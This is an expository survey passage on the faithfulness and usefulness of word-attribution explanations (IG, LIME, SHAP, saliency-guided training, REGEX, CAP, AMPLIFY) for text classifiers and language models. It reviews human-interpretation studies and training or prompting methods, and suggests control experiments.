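People can misread even a faithful heat map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short reviews with words in different shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers coloured the words at random to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word itself.

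Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. For the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in long reviews got lower ratings, and words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ones. Some people apparently rated what they themselves considered important. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

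Another 60 people rated real IG scores. Word length again affected the ratings, as did the word's rank within the sentence and how common the word was, but sentiment had no significant effect. Showing the scores as bars above the words removed the effect of length but not of rank. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment, but introduced a different bias related to word length.

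Neighbouring words also affect how people read a word's score. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study on Wikipedia sentences with 100 participants, reported in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real Shapley-based scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead.

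Jacovi and colleagues question whether heat maps should colour single words. SOC might avoid this problem because it can score "New York" as one phrase. But the trust rankings that Jin and colleagues collected for SOC don't show whether people read phrase scores more accurately.

In a heat map of "not good", an annotator may underestimate the score of "not" because the word is short, and could then correct the wrong word.

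### Whether training on rationales makes explanations more convincing

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) tests whether people prefer the explanations of a classifier trained on human rationales. It compares two convolutional networks that classify film reviews by giving every sentence a weight and basing the prediction on the weighted sum of the sentence vectors. One network learns its weights from labels alone, while the other also learns from 1,800 reviews in which people had marked the evidence, and weights each sentence by the probability that a person would mark it.

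Crowd workers saw two copies of the same review, each highlighting the three sentences that one of two networks had weighted most heavily, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. The study used the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Workers preferred the network trained on rationales for 43.47% of the reviews and the network trained without them for 20.48%, and judged the two equal for 36.14%. Even when the network was trained without rationales, workers preferred its top three sentences to three random ones for 57.23% of the reviews and preferred the random ones for only 15.66%.

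The network trained on rationales often selected opinions, such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", where the other network selected plot descriptions. It was also slightly more accurate (90.0% compared with 88.5%), but Strout and colleagues had picked the best of several training runs for each network.

This is good evidence that rationales make explanations more plausible. It doesn't show that rationales make explanations more faithful, because the workers judged whether the sentences supported the label, not whether the network had used them. Recent studies still use this kind of judgement. For instance, in *CafGa* (2025), experts chose the most helpful of three attributions, one made by a person and two by programs.

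More convincing explanations could also make errors harder to notice. When both networks misclassified a review, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues had too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, the less convincing explanation might be more helpful to a person looking for errors, because it would give them a reason to question the prediction.

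Explanations and the chance to correct them can also change how people see a model. In a questionnaire for *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the share of people who thought a simulated classifier's predictions were correct rose from 65% to 77% with correct explanations. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that earlier studies found benefits from interactive feedback mainly in tasks without a single right answer, where users adjusted the model to their own views.

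### How a heat map can prompt the wrong correction

A correction can do harm even when the scores are exact and the person reads them correctly. Suppose an annotator looks at an IG heat map of "not good", sees that "good" has no colour, and asks for its score to be raised to 1 because "good" is a positive word. In the toy classifier with a trainable weight, F = g − θng, the IG score of "good" is 1 − θ/2. This is 0 at the correct setting, θ = 2, and reaches 1 only at θ = 0, where "not" has no effect and the classifier outputs +1 for "not good". Labelling the text as negative, as REMOTE requires, would at least push θ up instead of down.

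Users can also mistake real associations for faults. In a 2024 case study of sentiment classification, Qu, Arguello and Wang cite the word "problems", which predicts positive sentiment in product reviews, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A user who removed the word's influence would discard useful evidence.

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) used experiments with people and simulations to find out how often users' changes to a model help. On average, letting users choose the features of a sentiment classifier did not improve it, and could make it generalise worse because of overfitting. A change that fixes the few texts a user has seen may not work on others.

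*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with image classifiers in which people who saw highlights unrelated to the model's reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation. In Arora and colleagues' study of text, participants who saw LIME highlights also reduced BERT's confidence less in the test rounds than those who saw none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

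REMOTE's annotators were less exposed to these risks than users who only click on words. Their labels, and facts such as "distressing" being a negative word, are correct whether or not the SOC scores are faithful. The heat map mainly affected which texts they wrote rules for and which words they mentioned. Yao and colleagues did not have anyone write rules without a heat map, so we don't know how much it contributed. Researchers could find out by comparing rules written with real scores, random scores and no scores.

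## Experiments in which models supply the scores for training and prompting

Researchers can also use attribution scores to train or prompt a model without asking people for word lists, marked texts or corrections, which take time to produce. A classifier can learn from its own scores, a large language model can set target scores for a smaller classifier, and a program can put high-scoring words into a prompt or a written explanation. Each procedure also adds something besides the scores, such as practice on incomplete texts or a hint about the answer, so an improvement doesn't show that the scores were faithful.

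### Training on the classifier's own scores

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that irrelevant words should have gradients close to zero. Their method, saliency-guided training, repeats these steps for every batch of texts:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding and add up its entries.
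2. Replace each of the k lowest-scoring words with the previous high-scoring word, which keeps the length of the text the same.
3. Run the classifier on the original text x and the altered text x̃.
4. Update the weights to reduce L_class + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

The KL divergence compares the two sets of class probabilities, and λ is 1 in all the experiments. The optimiser can lower this term by making the classifier less sensitive to the low-scoring words. The published definition of step 1 doesn't mention absolute values. If the program sorts signed sums, it will replace words with large negative sums, even though those words may matter a lot.

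For text, Ismail and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM and averaged the results over five runs. On film reviews, guided training raised the comprehensiveness of IG from 0.265 to 0.306 and improved its sufficiency, where lower is better, from 0.054 to 0.002. The gains were much smaller on the other two datasets, where IG's comprehensiveness rose from 0.099 to 0.104 (e-SNLI) and from 0.008 to 0.009 (FEVER). On both, random scores still had better sufficiency than IG after guided training (0.366 against 0.419 on e-SNLI).

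The results include only one figure per dataset for random scores, so they don't show whether random rankings improved too. They might have, because guided training exposes the classifier to incomplete texts.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) gives random scores for both kinds of training. Its method, REGEX, fine-tunes BERT with an explanation loss and two robustness losses. For the explanation loss, REGEX scores each token by the length of its IG vector, using 50 steps and a zero baseline, and masks the lowest-scoring 15% of tokens. The loss then pulls BERT's attention towards the IG scores, on both the full and the masked text. One robustness loss penalises large gradients of the classification loss. The other penalises the largest change in output found by a search over small changes to the embeddings. Training takes 2.1 times as long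 as usual.

The table compares the unregularised model (first number) with REGEX (second number) on test data from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues rescaled both measures so that higher is better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, IG | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, IG | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
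| IMDB | 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.17 |
| Yelp | 0.25 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.39 / 0.62 | 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.18 |
| Amazon, groceries | 0.27 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.16 |

On the first three datasets, IG improved much more than random scores did, so REGEX seems to have made IG's rankings more informative. On instrument reviews, sufficiency rose by 0.41 for IG and by 0.36 for random scores, so most of IG's improvement must come from how the classifier handles short fragments, whichever words they contain. IG's comprehensiveness fell on two of the Amazon datasets, although the paper's abstract reports better explanations in all settings. DeepLift and attention weights multiplied by their gradients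 generally improved more than IG.

Li and colleagues also trained models on SST with parts of the training objective removed. Comparing these models with the unregularised model shows which part mattered.

| Training on SST | IG, sufficiency | IG, comprehensiveness | DeepLift, sufficiency | DeepLift, comprehensiveness | Random, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
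| Explanation loss only | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Robustness losses only | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

With the explanation loss alone, the rankings beat random scores by no more than they did with ordinary training. Most of the improvement came from the robustness losses, which don't use attribution scores. Adding the explanation loss to them helped DeepLift but had a mixed effect on IG. It may have helped accuracy more, since F1 was 85.2 ± 2.8 with the robustness losses alone and 89.7 with both.

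The choice of attribution method for the explanation loss also made little difference to some results. Replacing IG with the length of the plain gradient changed the sufficiency of the gradient-weighted attention scores from 0.68 to 0.70 and their comprehensiveness from 0.56 to 0.55, but it lowered F1 to 83.5. These comparisons don't include masking random tokens or using random targets for the attention, so they don't show whether the explanation loss needs meaningful scores.

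### Whether self-guidance can correct a classifier

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative mainly because it contains a certain actor's name. Its logit for "negative" is 0.9s + 0.3d, where s is 1 if the name is present and d is 1 if the word "dull" is present. The gradients are 0.9 and 0.3, so saliency-guided training keeps the name and replaces "dull". This lowers the logit from 1.2 to 0.9, and the KL term penalises the difference. The optimiser can remove the penalty by shrinking the weight of "dull" from 0.3 to 0, which makes the classifier rely entirely on the name.

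REGEX's explanation loss has the same problem, because IG sets a higher attention target for the name than for "dull". The scores add no outside information about which words should matter, so only the labels can correct the classifier. They do so only if enough training texts contain "dull" without the name, or the name without a negative label.

The robustness losses might still weaken a shortcut, since they limit how strongly any small change can affect the output. Li and colleagues tried to change the predictions for 400 IMDB reviews by swapping named entities, such as people and places, and by expanding or contracting phrases. The attack succeeded on 11.7% of the reviews the unregularised model had classified correctly and 3.2% of those REGEX had classified correctly. This is direct evidence that the REGEX classifier depends less on such details, though it doesn't show which loss was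 responsible.

BERT trained with REGEX had a lower F1 than the unregularised model in 9 of the 12 combinations of training data and unseen test data, by up to 3.6 points. F1 should have risen if REGEX had generally moved BERT away from shortcuts. REGEX did make attributions more consistent between training runs, although they could still point to the same shortcut every time. For classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the average overlap between the top quarter of tokens rose from 0.36 to 0.49.

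A better test would be to plant a shortcut in the training texts, as Bastings and colleagues did, and change the planted token after self-guided training. Comparing the results with those from training that masks random tokens would show whether self-guidance weakens the shortcut, reinforces it or has no effect on it.

### Target scores from a large language model

A larger model can supply information that a small classifier lacks. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses Llama-3-8B to set target scores, called an attribution prior, for RoBERTa. The tasks are to sort short requests by intent, meaning what the user wants. The HWU64 dataset has 64 intents from everyday subjects, Banking77 has 77 from banking, and Clinc150 has 150 from ten subject areas.

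The researchers first examined scores from LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on Banking77. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, and both favoured words closely associated with the correct label. Similar classes often shared these words, and RoBERTa made most of its mistakes between such classes. For example, "alarm" supports both setting an alarm and asking about one, so a target helps separate the two classes if it rewards "check" but not if it rewards "alarm".

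Their method, Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP), therefore puts the full list of labels into Llama's prompt. It computes the scores as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the request with different words masked. Some copies mask a single word and others mask up to about half.
2. For each copy i, record the probability pᵢ that Llama gives the correct label, and convert it to zᵢ = −1/log pᵢ.
3. Find the word scores α that minimise Σ(zᵢ − α·mᵢ)² + 0.1‖α‖², where mᵢ has a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word masked.

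This is a linear regression on masked texts, as in LIME, but all the copies have equal weight and the second term discourages large scores. The copies on which Llama is almost certain can dominate the regression, because the conversion in step 2 gives them very large values of z. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises z from 1.4 to 9.5, but raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises z to 99.5.

The hybrid version normalises CAP and LIME scores from Llama and IG scores from a RoBERTa classifier trained on the labels alone. For each word, it takes either the mean or the maximum of the three, whichever works better on validation data. A new RoBERTa classifier then trains with an explanation loss, the squared distance between these combined scores and its own IG scores.

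The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed by accuracy on adversarial texts. The first three columns are for training with five examples per class.

| Source of targets | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 | Banking77, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 / 62.4 | 74.0 / 53.8 | 88.0 / 71.7 | 92.6 / 70.3 |
| IG | 77.0 / 65.8 | 79.1 / 56.6 | 89.6 / 72.3 | 93.0 / 77.9 |
| LIME | 77.1 / 67.0 | 78.5 / 57.0 | 89.2 / 74.5 | 92.8 / 75.9 |
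| CAP | 76.6 / 66.3 | 78.8 / 57.2 | 89.2 / 73.4 | 93.4 / 78.2 |
| IG and LIME | 77.9 / 66.4 | 78.6 / 57.1 | 89.6 / 73.4 | – |
| IG, LIME and CAP | 79.1 / 70.6 | 78.6 / 58.1 | 89.7 / 74.7 | 93.5 / 85.0 |

With five examples per class, every kind of target improved accuracy. But Llama's knowledge explains little of the improvement on Banking77 and Clinc150, where IG scores from a classifier trained on the same labels matched or nearly matched the full combination. Adding CAP to IG and LIME raised accuracy by 1.2 points on HWU64 and by less than 0.1 on the other two datasets. The gain on HWU64 also depends on how the scores are combined, since taking the mean instead of the maximum reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 77.4%. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, which can be large with so few examples.

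The adversarial results look stronger, especially the rise from 70.3% to 85.0% with all the data. However, the researchers chose the adversarial words using CAP scores, so the test favors classifiers trained on those scores. GPT-4o wrote the texts by adding words from another class to a request or by using them to replace the original class's words. Additions are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, but replacements may change it. If "set an alarm" becomes "check an alarm", a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. An independent test would use new requests written by people for pairs of similar classes.

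Two controls would help separate the effect of the scores from other benefits of the training. The first would shuffle each request's CAP scores among its words, keeping the same values but assigning them to the wrong words. If accuracy still rose, the explanation loss would be helping for some other reason, perhaps by discouraging extreme scores. The second would train RoBERTa on Llama's probabilities for all the labels, without any word scores. This would show whether the word scores add useful information beyond those probabilities.

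CAP could in principle correct a shortcut that self-guided training cannot. Llama should have learned no association between an invented token and a banking request, so the token's CAP score should be near zero. The hybrid may lose this advantage, because a RoBERTa classifier trained on the labels would rely on the token and could give it an IG score of 1. If its CAP and LIME scores are both 0, the target is ⅓ when the hybrid takes the mean and 1 when it takes the maximum. With the maximum, the explanation loss would train the new classifier to use the shortcut.

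### Key words in prompts

A program can also put high-scoring words directly into a language model's prompt. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, did this with a method called AMPLIFY. Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of computation, and companies often don't give users access to them, so AMPLIFY takes the scores from a small proxy model instead:

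1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the task.
2. Find validation questions that the large model answers wrongly. Keep those on which GPT-2 most strongly prefers a wrong answer to the right one.
3. Compute gradient times input in GPT-2 for the right answer, and take the five highest-scoring words of each question.
4. Put these questions into the prompt as worked examples. Before each answer, add a sentence saying that the five words are important clues to it.

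At test time, the large model follows the pattern by naming key words in the new question before answering. The program doesn't compute attribution scores for the new question.

Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, including detecting sarcasm, judging causes and spotting translation errors. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Chain-of-thought prompts contain reasoning written by people.

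| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Chain of thought | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| AMPLIFY | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| AMPLIFY, random examples | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| AMPLIFY, examples with the weakest preference for a wrong answer | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| AMPLIFY, examples with the most faithful scores | 64.3 | 69.7 |

AMPLIFY improved on answer-only prompts by 10 to 12 points, but most of this gain disappeared when the examples were random, even though they still came with key words. The choice of examples therefore matters more than the presence of key words. Oddly, the examples with the strongest and the weakest preference for a wrong answer both did much better than random ones, which should fall in between. This may be because the random examples also included questions the large model had answered correctly. If so, the benefit would come from showing the model questions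 it had answered incorrectly.

The main comparisons include neither a prompt with the same chosen examples but no key words nor one with five random words from each question, so we can't tell how much the attribution scores contribute. Krishna and colleagues did vary the attribution method, which made some difference. Average accuracy with the plain gradient was 64.9% for GPT-3 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5, compared with 67.0% and 72.5% for gradient times input in the same experiment. Choosing examples by the faithfulness of their scores worked better than choosing them at random, but not as well as AMPLIFY's usual selection.

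Even perfectly faithful scores would describe GPT-2, not the large model. They may help by identifying words relevant to the question, which is information about the task. Prompts made using GPT-2 without any fine-tuning were also useful, with average accuracies of 62.2% and 65.4%, although the proxy model affects both the key words and the choice of examples.

Some of the tests were also very small. The published percentages for the sarcasm task match a test set of 36 questions, so GPT-3.5's rise from 75.0% to 91.6% means six more correct answers. The models tested are now several generations old, and the results may not carry over to models that already reason at length before answering.

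### Important words as feedback on explanations

When a language model explains its answer in sentences, it may leave out words that influenced the answer. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, asked models to revise their explanations after receiving a list of five important words from the input. They compared lists from IG, attention in the final layer, and the model itself, prompted to rank the words. IG used the end-of-text token as its baseline and needed 500 to 1,000 steps. In a fourth version, the model wrote a critique of its own explanation instead of receiving a word list.

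To measure faithfulness, the researchers had GPT-4o insert an adjective or adverb into the input. If the model's answer changed, the inserted word must have influenced it, so they counted the explanation of the new answer as unfaithful if it didn't contain that word. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three reasoning tasks. The initial explanations were unfaithful in 54.8% of cases.

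| Feedback | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| Words named by the model | 39.0 | 37.2 |
| Attention | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| IG | 38.8 | 36.3 |

Word lists clearly helped more than written critiques. Text length does not explain the difference, since the critiques led to longer explanations. The three lists gave almost the same result, so IG, despite its axioms and heavy computation, had no visible advantage over asking the model which words mattered.

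The test also favours word lists because the model is told to use the listed words in its explanation, and the test then checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. If an input has 20 words and the model always uses all five listed words, even a random list would include the inserted word a quarter of the time, reducing the unfaithful share from 54.8% to about 41%. An explanation also passes if it merely repeats the word, for instance by calling someone "the tired man" without saying that his tiredness affected the answer.

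None of the comparisons uses random words as a control, which would show how much of the improvement, from 54.8% to about 36%, comes from the rankings. Counting how often each method's top five words include the inserted word would be a more direct check, because that word is already known to have changed the answer.

G-TEx, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, builds a graph from the tokens with the highest attribution scores and passes it through an added network layer that guides the written explanation. Wang and Atanasova's method had lower rates of unfaithfulness than those published for G-TEx, but they caution that the experiments may differ in their data and inserted words. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model words identified as important by SHAP, LIME, a version of LRP or gradient times input while the model edits a text to change its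 label.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains the model instead of prompting it. A program finds the most influential word by erasing words from the input, then builds a one-word explanation for the model to learn. But training changes the model, so the word that was most influential before training may not be afterwards.

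### Information about the model or about the task

A faithful explanation of a model's answer should help someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this on questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and a smaller model's answer. It then predicted the smaller model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The smaller models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

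One set of explanations came from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect. Naming the highest-scoring sentence increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and top-scoring sentences did better than random ones. Naming the highest-scoring token made almost no difference (−1.1 to +0.6 points). A single token may be too little for a reader to work with, even if its score is correct. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution results as a more fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

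The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, with gains of 18 to 24 points. To test whether this reasoning described the model or just helped solve the task, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much. This suggests that most of the gain came from information about the passage and the question.

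The same exchange would work for the word lists in Wang and Atanasova's experiment. If the words that IG ranks highest in Qwen improved Llama's explanations as much as the words it ranks highest in Llama, the lists would be supplying information about the task rather than about Llama. For AMPLIFY, researchers could adapt a test from *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), which removes the most important words from an explanation and checks whether the model can still choose an answer. Removing the key words from the worked examples, while keeping the questions and answers, would show whether the large model had been using those words.
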